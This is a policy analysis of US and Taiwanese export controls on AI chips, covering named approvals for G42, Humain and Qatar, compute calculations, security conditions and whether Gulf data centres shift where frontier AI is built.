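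Taiwanese companies now need a permit to ship controlled goods to anyone on the list (MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025)). The listing is not a complete ban, but it lets Taiwan punish violations under its own law instead of leaving enforcement to Washington.

Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC probably had little immediate effect on trade. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reports that local technology companies saw little impact because they had already reduced their business with the two firms. The listing also does not solve the problem that Sophgo exposed, since an exporter may not know that a customer is buying for Huawei.

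The listing came about a month after new American guidance on Huawei's AI chips, and the trade administration said that it had drawn mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. Taiwan was therefore aligning its controls with those of its partners. These controls restrict what Taiwanese companies export, but they don't give anyone a reason to build data centres in Taiwan.

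### Are the data centres a response to US controls on China?

There is little evidence that Taiwan's data centres are a result of US export controls on China. Foxconn announced its first large centre ten months before Washington restricted the H20, and already had H100s running in Kaohsiung in 2024. Taiwan's projects also serve aims that would exist even if Nvidia could sell freely in China, from local-language models to backup communications. Some of those aims are a response to China, including the wish for language models that don't repeat Beijing's view of Taiwan, but not to the limits on what American companies may sell there.

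The orders are too small to have replaced Nvidia's Chinese sales. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, Foxconn's 10,000 GB300s would bring in $500 million, about a ninth of the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to April 2025. Nvidia may have promoted the Foxconn project harder because it was losing sales in China, though it had reason to support its main manufacturing partners anyway.

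Taiwan's share of Nvidia's output is so small that its buyers could probably have found 10,000 chips without the export controls. The controls could have helped them indirectly, by freeing packaging capacity that Nvidia had needed for H20s, but Foxconn's chairman named electricity, not chips, as the reason for building in stages.

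## How does the United States decide who in the Gulf may receive chips?

The United States approves chip buyers in the Gulf largely by name. Between November 2025 and November 2026 it authorised set amounts for G42 and Humain, let a short list of organisations in the UAE receive chips without individual licences, and agreed on an allowance for Qatar. It has disclosed who may receive the chips and, in most cases, how many, but very little about the security conditions.

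### The May 2025 framework

The approvals for the UAE stem from a technology cooperation framework that the two governments agreed on during President Trump's visit in May 2025. It covered the 1-gigawatt data centre and the 5-gigawatt campus around it, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The framework was not an export licence, so Nvidia still needed the Commerce Department's approval before it could ship anything to G42.

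Both governments present investment and chip access as part of the same relationship, and the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, linked the decision to the May partnership. He also listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

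American companies received chips before Emirati ones. Microsoft already had its Biden-era licences, and the first approvals under the framework left G42 out. Washington can police an American company more easily because US courts can reach its headquarters and most of its assets.

### How large were the November 2025 approvals?

On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limits each company to "the equivalent of" 35,000 GB300s. Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes this as a limit on computing power, so either company could presumably buy a larger number of weaker chips.

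The wording matters most for Humain, which is also installing 13,000 AMD chips. Commerce has not published a method for converting other chips into GB300s, so it is unclear how much of Humain's allowance the AMD chips would use, or whether they count towards it.

TPP makes it possible to compare these approvals with the limits in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia's data sheet for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, lists 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity. That is 15,000 trillion per chip, so:

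- TPP of one GB300 = 15,000 × 4 = 60,000
- TPP of 35,000 GB300s = 35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion

The regulations require using the 4-bit figure, which overstates the GB300's advantage over the H100 because the H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode. At 8 bits, a GB300 performs 5,000 trillion operations per second, and its TPP would be 40,000.

| | TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Each November 2025 approval, by the official formula | 2.1 billion | 133,000 |
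| The same approval, calculated at 8 bits | 1.4 billion | 88,000 |
| Abandoned country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Abandoned country cap, with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Abandoned allowance for an approved national company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Under the official formula, each company's approval was 2.7 times the three-year cap the Biden administration had planned for a whole country. Calculated at 8-bit precision, it was still 1.8 times the cap.

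The old rule also offered a route besides the country cap. If BIS had made G42 an approved national company, it could have had 5.06 billion TPP in the UAE by 2027, more than twice what the November licence allowed. The Trump administration's first approvals were therefore generous compared with the country cap, but smaller than the Biden rule could have allowed a company the US government trusted.

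### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS replaced individual licences with a list of approved recipients in the UAE. It published the terms in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, and they took effect on 10 July.

BIS first moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group with the easiest access to licence exceptions. Because the destination-based licence requirement for chips does not apply to countries in A:5, this move alone would have ended it for the UAE.

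BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the licence requirement for the UAE on the most powerful chips, such as the GB300, despite the new country group. For less powerful data-centre chips, it added the UAE to the regulation by name. Exporters now need a licence for either kind unless BIS has approved the final recipient and every end user in the UAE.

The table shows who has that approval. The third column refers to Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that also covers some military goods, satellites and industrial equipment.

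| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Strategic Trade Authorization? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud arm, Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
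| All other organisations | No | No | Not applicable |

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) concludes that the list matters more than the new country group, because an Emirati company not on the list gains nothing from the change. The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned companies and government contractors. G42 could not use this exemption if its own approval lapsed, even though Reuters called it "state-run" in *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (Business Recorder, 2025).

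Some companies that might expect to be on the list are missing. Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, has no entry, and the G42 entry names only one subsidiary. These omissions need not delay Stargate UAE if Khazna provides the building and G42 or OpenAI receives and uses the chips. The American companies CoreWeave and Anthropic, an AI developer, are also missing.

The rule doesn't limit the number of chips. G42 can import as many as it can buy until April 2027, whereas its November 2025 licence capped imports at the equivalent of 35,000 chips. The rule also omits the figure of 500,000 chips a year that negotiators discussed in May 2025. If the two governments later agreed on an annual limit, they haven't published it.

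### What happens to G42 on 6 April 2027?

G42 and Core42 have 270 days to become "U.S. companies". If they miss the deadline, they must apply for approval as other Emirati companies do. BIS did not define "U.S. company", so G42 might have to move its headquarters to the United States, incorporate there, or sell a majority stake to American owners. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, so it may expect ownership to be the test.

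G42 will probably need a decision from Washington even if new owners make it a US company. BIS put the US-company condition in its explanation of the rule, but under the binding text the approval ends on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

Other companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion, a formal answer from BIS on how the rules apply. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to inform the company. BIS considers US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's record and ability to comply with the rules.

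### Why BIS gave the UAE special treatment

BIS justified the rule mainly by citing the military alliance with the UAE. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status only India shared at the time. BIS also cited the UAE's work against Iran and its allies and credited it with "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran in 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy and to the revenue that the exports would create for American companies.

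The economic reasons were that the UAE is America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that the bureau keeps an export control officer in the country to help stop diversion.

Only the points about export controls bear directly on whether chips might end up in China. Help against Iran and investment in America are reasons to reward the UAE, but companies in a reliable military ally can still resell chips. BIS evidently recognised this, because it gave the UAE a better status but kept checking companies individually.

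### One order, four buyers

Suppose four buyers each order 1,000 GB300s. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 60,000, far above the 4,800 threshold, so US controls apply to all four orders. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the buyer and the location.

An exporter needs no licence to send chips to G42 in Abu Dhabi if G42 or OpenAI will use them, because both companies are on the list. If an unlisted Emirati bank will use some of the chips, the exemption no longer applies. According to a memo by the law firm Skadden, published by Conventus Law, the final recipient and every end user must have approval, and checking the purchaser is not enough. The purchaser doesn't need to be on the list, so a server manufacturer or finance company could buy the chips for G42.

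The exporter must still check for prohibited military uses and for Chinese customers above the limit BIS set in November 2026. It must also check the shipping date, because a shipment after 6 April 2027 would need a licence if BIS had not renewed G42's approval.

An exporter needs a licence to ship chips to an unlisted firm in Dubai, even though the UAE is in group A:5. The firm can wait for that licence or ask BIS to list it, which would also cover later orders. The rule offers favourable review only to MGX, so the firm has no public assurance about the outcome.

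An order of 1,000 chips for Humain in Riyadh also needs a licence, because Saudi Arabia is among the D-group countries under the chip controls. Humain already has authorisation for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, and this order would use less than 3% of it. Once Humain has used up the allowance, it will need a new decision from Washington.

A cloud company headquartered in the United States still needs a licence to send the chips to Saudi Arabia. Amazon would need one to send the 1,000 chips to a data centre in Riyadh, but not to send them to its own subsidiary in Abu Dhabi or to Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted US-headquartered companies from the licence requirement it added for Singapore and four other countries in November 2026, provided the exporter files reports. That exemption does not extend to the Gulf.

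Amazon therefore has an easier route into Singapore than into Saudi Arabia, even though BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in Singapore. It also has a practical reason to prefer Abu Dhabi to Riyadh. Humain plans to install up to 150,000 chips in a facility with Amazon. The advanced chips will need licences, and Commerce has not made clear whether chips that Amazon buys for the site would count towards Humain's allowance.

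### Qatar's allowance

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a separate agreement with Qatar. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) uses "SI" (Super Intelligence) as the Trump administration's term for AI.

Commerce requires American companies to operate, but not to own, the centres that may receive 200,000 of the 300,000 chips, although news reports have described these centres as American-owned. Qai and its partner Brookfield could therefore own a building, and perhaps the hardware inside, while an American cloud company ran it. The owners would bear the cost and earn the rent, but the operator would control who can use the chips, which is probably what Washington cares about most.

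The limit of 300,000 chips is looser than the one for G42 and Humain because Commerce did not name a model. That many H200s would total about 4.7 billion TPP, while the same number of GB300s would total 18 billion, and newer chips would total even more. Commerce values the exports at tens of billions of dollars. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, 300,000 chips would cost $15 billion, so the department probably expects more expensive models or is including other equipment.

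The Commerce Department has promised to authorise exports, but it announced no exemption like the UAE's, so exporters will presumably still need licences before delivering chips within the allowance.

### What is known about the security conditions

Commerce made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not describe them. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that the parties had not settled all the details when the approvals became public.

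The Qatar announcement is slightly more informative. It mentions requirements on physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, and compares them to those in earlier deals in the region, so G42 and Humain probably have the same kinds of conditions.

Each kind of safeguard deals with a different way of losing control of the chips. Physical security makes it harder to remove a server and resell it. Limits on remote access are meant to stop unauthorised users from renting the chips. Customer checks help the operator find out who owns the company placing an order, since a Chinese firm could rent through a subsidiary outside China. Reporting gives BIS a record that it can compare with sales and shipping data.

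Some Emirati companies have already built compliance systems for earlier US licences. Morgan Lewis describes measures against physical theft, cyberattacks and diversion, and expects American officials to treat them as a model for other companies in the region. G42 is testing a system to show American officials who uses its chips, which could make undeclared use easier to spot. The system's value depends on whether officials can check the data independently, because a customer list from the operator won't reveal a customer who has lied about its ownership.

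The public does not know how often the companies must report, whether American inspectors can visit without notice, or what happens after a minor breach. Commerce also has not published any rules on Chinese equipment inside the data centres. It has promised that BIS will monitor compliance, but outsiders have no standard for judging the results.

### What Washington gets in return

The approvals are good evidence that the US government wants to do more than prevent diversion. The Commerce Department described the November 2025 decisions as a way to promote American "AI dominance" and promised further exports of the American "technology stack", meaning the chips, software and services that work together. If the government only wanted to prevent diversion, it could demand strict security and care less about the operator's nationality.

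In practice, the United States favours American operators in both the UAE and Qatar. Eight American companies have approval in the UAE with no expiry date, while G42 has to become American or apply again. In Qatar, two-thirds of the chip allowance is for centres that American companies operate. American operators may well be safer, but the arrangement also gives them much of the business and makes it harder for Chinese suppliers to return.

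Whether the United States trades chips for investment is harder to establish. The Qatar announcement describes the chip deal as following a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, and BIS listed Emirati investment among its reasons for the July rule. Neither document makes a particular shipment depend on a particular investment. But The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for chips.

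The totals are a poor measure of what Washington receives. Qatar's $1.2 trillion is more than five times its annual economic output, and it covers a broad partnership that includes more than direct investment. Some of that business would have happened without the chips. More specific commitments are better evidence of a bargain because observers can check whether they are kept. G42, for example, promised to match its data centres at home with investment in the United States.

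The alliance with the UAE also influenced the terms. BIS upgraded the UAE in July 2026, months after the campaign against Iran, and named the UAE's help in it as a reason. The first G42 licence came before the campaign, so the war can explain the upgrade but not the original decision to allow chips.

### Named approvals or general rules

Approving companies by name lets Washington consider the differences between them. G42 has a history with both American partners and Chinese suppliers, whereas another Emirati company might have neither. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the UAE belongs to none of the four main international export control groups. Trusting every company based there because of its country would therefore be a considerable risk.

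Approving companies by name also gives Washington leverage. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and investments before it received its licence, and the April 2027 deadline presses it to change its ownership. Washington would have less influence if meeting a published standard gave G42 a permanent right to chips. BIS can also change the list at any time, for example if an approved company breaks its promises.

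Speed is a weaker argument for this approach. G42's first approval came six months after the May 2025 framework, and the UAE reported its first delivery about six months later. The July 2026 rule should be faster for companies already on the list, and the 30-day limit may help new applicants. BIS expects the rule to cut licence applications by only about 50 a year, although one application can cover a very large order.

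The uncertainty is hardest on companies that have to plan several years ahead. Filling Stargate UAE with chips will take years, but G42 cannot be sure that it will be able to import any without a licence after April 2027. Humain knows that G42 received better treatment but has no published list of steps that would earn it the same. A lender considering a Saudi data centre has to estimate the risk that the building will be ready before the United States approves the chips for export.

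Mohammed Soliman made a similar argument in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute. He supports the Gulf deals but wants Commerce to publish the security requirements and set a standard time between approval and delivery. AI chips lose value as newer models appear, so a long delay can reduce the return on a data centre.

General rules can be unpredictable too. The AI Diffusion Rule set caps and allowances years in advance, but officials abandoned it four months after issuing it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis. The firm expects the UAE rule to serve as a template for other partners. Squire Patton Boggs is more cautious, because nothing in the rule indicates that BIS will use it elsewhere. The Qatar deal supports that caution, since Commerce allowed Qatar a fixed number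 of chips and announced no change to its country group.

Published rules have a stronger advantage for oversight. If BIS published its security standards, Congress and rival companies could ask why one applicant qualified and another did not. When the conditions are private, they cannot tell whether BIS rejected a company for weak security or because its government had offered less investment, so favouritism is difficult to detect or rule out.

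However, the 2018 export control law allows BIS to publish rules without inviting public comment, as it did with the UAE rule. BIS also issued the November 2026 rule without prior notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), although it invited comments for 60 days afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president.

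A small group of senior officials also decides which companies join the UAE list. The published procedure leaves out the Departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review licence applications. This may speed up decisions, but it gives the departments with expertise in weapons and nuclear technology no guaranteed part in them.

Washington could publish minimum standards for site security, customer checks and reporting and still keep most of its leverage, because it would still decide which companies to approve. Some details, such as the layout of a site's defences, should stay secret because they would help an attacker. But applicants need to know the general standards to prepare, and outsiders need to know them to judge whether Washington applies them consistently.

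## Do licences for the Gulf change where frontier AI is built?

US licences have made large AI sites in the Gulf possible, but very little frontier computing had moved there by December 2026. The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, and the Gulf sites that have opened since are small. The planned sites are big enough to matter by 2030 if their developers can find the power, money and tenants to complete them.

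### How many chips fit in a gigawatt?

Some announcements give megawatts and others give chips, so comparing them requires a conversion rate. Humain's October 2026 programme and Foxconn's planned GB300 centre give both figures:

- Humain: 84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 chips = 3.1 kilowatts per chip
- Foxconn: 27,000 kilowatts ÷ 10,000 chips = 2.7 kilowatts per chip

At those rates, a gigawatt powers between 320,000 and 370,000 chips.

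Both rates are well above the 1.9 kilowatts per chip implied by TrendForce's estimate for a GB300 server. The server figure leaves out other equipment on the site, such as cooling and storage, which the project totals probably include. The rate also depends on the chip model, since Humain's first 6,000 chips need 2.3 kilowatts each and the Vera Rubin chips planned for 2027 need 3.3.

Other estimates are closer to the server figure. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 100,000 GB200 chips and more than 200 megawatts, or just over 2 kilowatts per chip. Mohammed Soliman, in a memo for the Middle East Institute, assumes roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which is 2 kilowatts each. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could power about 100,000 chips at the server figure, but only 64,000 to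 74,000 at the rates for Humain and Foxconn.

### How the Gulf compares with the United States, China and the world

The table uses the lower chip counts. Spending is converted to gigawatts at Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Place or company | Operating | Planned | Planned capacity in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | None announced; buildings for 200 MW complete | 5 GW | 1.6–1.9 million |
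| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | About 25 MW | 3 GW by 2030 | 960,000–1.1 million |
| Qatar | Unclear | 0.8–0.9 GW by the end of 2028 | up to 300,000 |
| Taiwan (largest known sites) | About 7.5 MW at Foxconn's cluster and Nano4 | About 220 MW at Foxconn and Shalun | 71,000–81,000 |
| OpenAI, all locations | More than 200 MW at Abilene in December 2025 | At least 20 GW with Nvidia and Broadcom | 6.4–7.4 million |
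| United States | About 75% of world AI computing power in 2025 | $670 billion of spending by its largest technology companies in 2026, equal to 18–22 GW | 5.7–8.3 million |
| China | Less than 25% of world AI computing power in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| World | 100% | Almost $1 trillion of spending in 2026, equal to 26–33 GW | 8.5–12 million |

The Gulf plans total almost 9 gigawatts, and most of that capacity has no firm contracts yet. At Abu Dhabi's cost per gigawatt, the largest American technology companies could build more than twice as much with one year's spending of $670 billion. This estimate is rough, because some of that money goes to sites outside the United States and some pays for equipment that will start work in later years. OpenAI's programme with the chip designer Broadcom also uses custom chips, which may draw a different amount of power.

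The gap in operating capacity is wider. Abilene had more than 200 megawatts running a year before Khazna finished buildings of the same size in Abu Dhabi. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also point to a cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined. The UAE does have some AI chips outside the campus, including at least 21,000 that Microsoft had installed by November 2025.

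China's share is the least certain figure in the table. The 25% is a ceiling because it covers everything outside the United States, including the European Union's share of less than 5%. China's true share could also be higher than public data suggest. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) warns that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects and that the gaps are worst for China. It also cites an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity. That estimate is lower than 75% probably because it includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

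The International Energy Agency expects data centres of all kinds to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. That is an average of 108 gigawatts. If every Gulf project in the table opened by then and ran at full power, they would use about 8% of that. The Gulf would be an important location for AI, but still a much smaller one than the United States is today.

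### What is the capacity for?

A developer can use a large cluster to train a new model, serve a finished one to users, or rent out computing power to other companies. How the cluster is used affects how much its location matters to the US government.

Training a frontier model abroad would move the most sensitive part of the work, because the site would hold the developer's training data and methods as well as the weights of a model that nobody else has yet. Training can take place almost anywhere with enough power, since no user is waiting for an answer, but it needs a very large cluster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 megawatts as large but "no longer frontier-training scale". The Taiwanese centres and Humain's AMD cluster are therefore too small to compete with the leading American training sites, while the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would be big enough.

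Serving users is less sensitive than training, but the operator still has to keep a copy of the model's weights on the site, and anyone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that developers also run models for their own research, so a site that does no training may still be part of frontier development.

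Renting chips to local companies has the smallest effect on where frontier AI is built. An Emirati bank that runs a customer service model in Abu Dhabi gains a local supplier, and the American cloud company gains a customer, but neither needs a frontier training cluster for this.

Among frontier developers, xAI has the clearest plan to train models in the Gulf, at its planned data centre with Humain, though the site's progress is unclear. OpenAI's published plans for Abu Dhabi are mostly about serving users in the UAE and the surrounding region, and the AMD cluster in Saudi Arabia is for inference.

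Inference may also take up more of the world's AI capacity in the next few years, which would make the Gulf more useful to American companies even if they train at home. Brookings cites modelling by the consultancy McKinsey in which inference overtakes training in energy use from 2027, but also a 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear because higher demand could lead developers to train larger models.

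### Where companies would build without the licences

A licence lets a company send chips to the Gulf but doesn't give it a reason to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues studied the reasons by modelling the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, including the United States and the UAE but not Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Taiwan. Their model combines costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years with the value of the business at the end. The result for the United States is about $10 billion.

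Time to power was the largest influence they found. They measure it from when a project has its main permits and a power source to when its first chips run, and estimate it at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The table shows how much various changes would reduce the value of the American site.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
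| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, mostly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

Delays in building a data centre are expensive because the owner loses revenue from customers who want computing power now. Cheap land and labour matter much less than building quickly, because chips and other computer equipment make up most of the cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

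The UAE ranked first, with a site worth 3.5% more than the American one, or about $350 million. If a six-month lead in construction is worth $353 million, the UAE's two-month lead accounts for about $120 million of this. The rest must come from differences in other costs, such as taxes and power.

This advantage is small, and a licence delay could cancel it. If the building were ready but the chips were still awaiting approval, a six-month delay would cost about as much as the UAE gains from its location. G42's six-month wait for its first licence probably cost it little, because the chips still arrived well before Khazna finished the campus buildings. A similar delay in 2028, with a gigawatt of buildings ready, would be far more damaging.

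The result also depends heavily on events in the two countries. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, it would overtake the UAE. The ranking leaves out the 2026 war with Iran. In a scenario with a short war, a six-month delay and higher insurance and building costs, the UAE site would be worth 1.7% less than the American one. The gap would be 7.8% in a scenario with a long war.

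All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions. The model assumes that each GB200 rents for $10 an hour and that customers use 70% of the available time. If rents fell sharply, a month of lost revenue would matter less and electricity prices would matter more, which could favour the Gulf. The 22 months is also an estimate based partly on announced schedules. OpenAI got the first 147 megawatts at Abilene running in 13 months. The builders of Stargate UAE were still preparing its first phase for operation 19 months after the project was announced.

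American companies' interest in the Gulf therefore depends largely on how hard it becomes to build at home. In 2023 a new American power source waited five years on average for a grid connection, whereas in the period from 2000 to 2007 the average wait was under two years. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive, and some take five. Developers can avoid part of the queue by installing gas turbines on site, but turbines are also in short supply.

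Local opposition is growing too. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months of 2026, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed new local centres. Some counties have stopped new construction, and several states are considering bans. A company that cannot get a permit in one state can try another, so these measures may move more projects within the United States than out of it.

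### American policy in November 2026

The US Senate passed a bill on 19 November 2026 to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will be penalized* that the bill would also make data centres pay for their electricity and for grid upgrades. The bill then went to the House. If it became law and shortened construction times by several months, it could do more to keep data centres in the United States than refusing to license chips for the Gulf.

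The next day President Trump threatened American companies that build data centres abroad with "a tremendous tax", saying that China would otherwise "take all of them". He gave no details and admitted that he had not yet told his officials. He also said that his administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026).

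Three days later the Commerce Department announced Qatar's chip allowance, most of it for centres run by American companies, even though the president had just threatened to tax American operators for going to the Gulf. The tax may never be imposed, but companies planning a site for 2028 have to take the threat into account. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes it as a new risk to $153 billion of planned Gulf projects.

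The effect would depend on who has to pay. A G42 company is building Stargate UAE, so a tax on American companies that build data centres might miss that project but hit Microsoft, which invests in the UAE directly. A tax on rented computing power would cover Stargate UAE. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty about US policy and the turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had just resigned, could benefit technology companies in the region.

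A fairly low tax could change companies' decisions. At Abu Dhabi prices, building and equipping a 100-megawatt site costs $3 billion to $3.8 billion, so a one-off tax of about 10% would cancel the $350 million advantage in the Carnegie model. Companies that cannot get power at home might still pay the tax.

### Does the Gulf add computing power or just move it?

Supporters of the licences assume that America needs more electricity and capital for AI than it can find quickly at home. Soliman describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" in which total available computing power determines who leads. The Gulf states have gas, sunshine, land and large state funds, so in his view partnerships there help the United States stay ahead.

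Critics reply that every chip sent to the Gulf is one fewer for American data centres. They have the better evidence for 2026, because Nvidia was short of chips. If Washington had refused G42's licence, the world's total computing power would probably have been about the same, with slightly more of it in the United States.

The supporters' case is stronger for the years after that. Chipmakers are expanding, and if their output grows faster than the American power supply, chips could sit unused in warehouses while the Gulf has spare electricity. Sites in Abu Dhabi would then add to the total. But construction would have to start before the American power shortage became that severe, so Washington has to decide based on forecasts.

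Money is a weaker reason to build in the Gulf, because Gulf money can also pay for data centres in America. MGX invested in the American Stargate venture, and the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Some of that investment may depend on chip access, so refusing the licences could cost American projects some funding. But the pledge averages $140 billion a year across all industries, only about a fifth of what the largest American technology companies are spending on AI data centres in 2026.

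### American technology and Chinese suppliers

Another argument for the licences is that they make American technology the standard in the region and leave less room for Chinese companies. Soliman expects other governments to copy the arrangement and American cloud companies to use Gulf sites to reach customers in Asia and Africa. G42's decision to give up Chinese hardware is the best evidence that access to American chips can change a buyer's behaviour.

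The licences have kept Chinese suppliers out of particular AI projects, but not out of the Gulf. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent almost a decade building data centres, telecoms networks and other systems in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, and that this equipment is still in use. It describes the turn towards American partners as fragile.

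A Gulf company that buys Nvidia chips can still use them to run Chinese models, because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. American chip designers would still earn money from the sale, and Washington would keep some control over the hardware.

The supporters have evidence that American companies are well placed. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, and looked up who operated them. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% by value, because they tended to run the largest ones. Chinese companies ran 5% by value, including projects inside China. These figures have large gaps, though, because the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, before the big Gulf deals, and could not identify an operator for 36% of the value.

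### A strategic asset abroad

Critics also object to putting some of America's most valuable technology under another government's authority. Brookings lists several dangers:

- Spies or employees could steal a model's weights or tamper with the system.
- The host country's courts and security services could demand data or changes to how the site operates.
- If American companies came to depend on the site, the host government could use that dependence in a dispute.
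- An enemy could attack the buildings.

Supporters answer that an American company must obey American law wherever it operates. Richardson and colleagues base this on the nationality principle, under which a state can claim authority over its own companies' conduct abroad. Washington could, for example, order an American operator in Abu Dhabi to keep records of its customers or refuse to serve one of them. American operators therefore give the United States a way to control chips it has already allowed out of the country.

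That legal authority has limits, because the host government has police on the ground and controls the electricity, the buildings and the staff's visas. If the two governments gave an American operator conflicting orders, the outcome would depend on how much each could hurt the operator. Similarly, Lawfare notes that American regulators can set security standards for sites at home but have fewer means to enforce them overseas.

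According to Defense.info, data centres in the United States share the weakness that strikes on Gulf data centres revealed, including a cluster a few miles from the Pentagon. That is a good reason to protect American sites better, but it doesn't remove the additional risks of working under a foreign government.

These risks grow as more of the work moves abroad. OpenAI could lose a cluster that serves users in the Middle East and still train its next model in Texas, but it would be in a much worse position if half its training capacity were in Abu Dhabi. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have guarded against this with its 7% limit for countries such as the UAE, but the July 2026 rule has no such limit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the United States keep working with the UAE and Saudi Arabia but use safeguards to stop them from overtaking it in computing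 power.

The Cipher Brief describes a dispute between technology industry leaders and security hawks in both American political parties, who fear that chips or data will leak from the Gulf to China. Some also worry that American companies will build in the Gulf what they would otherwise have built at home.

### Autocratic governments

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are monarchies, and some critics don't want them to have much influence over AI even if no chip reaches China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting the data centres will help decide who controls AI and how people use it. They fear that authoritarian governments will use it for repression and military power. They also expect such governments to hide accidents, which would make an AI race led by them more dangerous. They want democracies to pool their energy, money and supply chains, and to speed up permits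 and grid connections.

A government that hosts a data centre can't necessarily use it. If OpenAI rents the chips and Oracle runs the system, Emirati officials cannot simply start training a military model on it. The critics' argument applies more directly to computing power that the state owns or can use without restriction. The July 2026 rule supports their argument because it lets UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence.

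Supporters can reply that withholding gigawatts of computing power would not prevent repression. Cameras, phone records and face recognition need far less hardware, and Chinese companies already sell such systems. American involvement might also give Washington some influence over how its partners use AI, though there is little public evidence that it has tried to use the chip deals this way. The conditions the Commerce Department has described cover security and customer checks, not surveillance or human rights.

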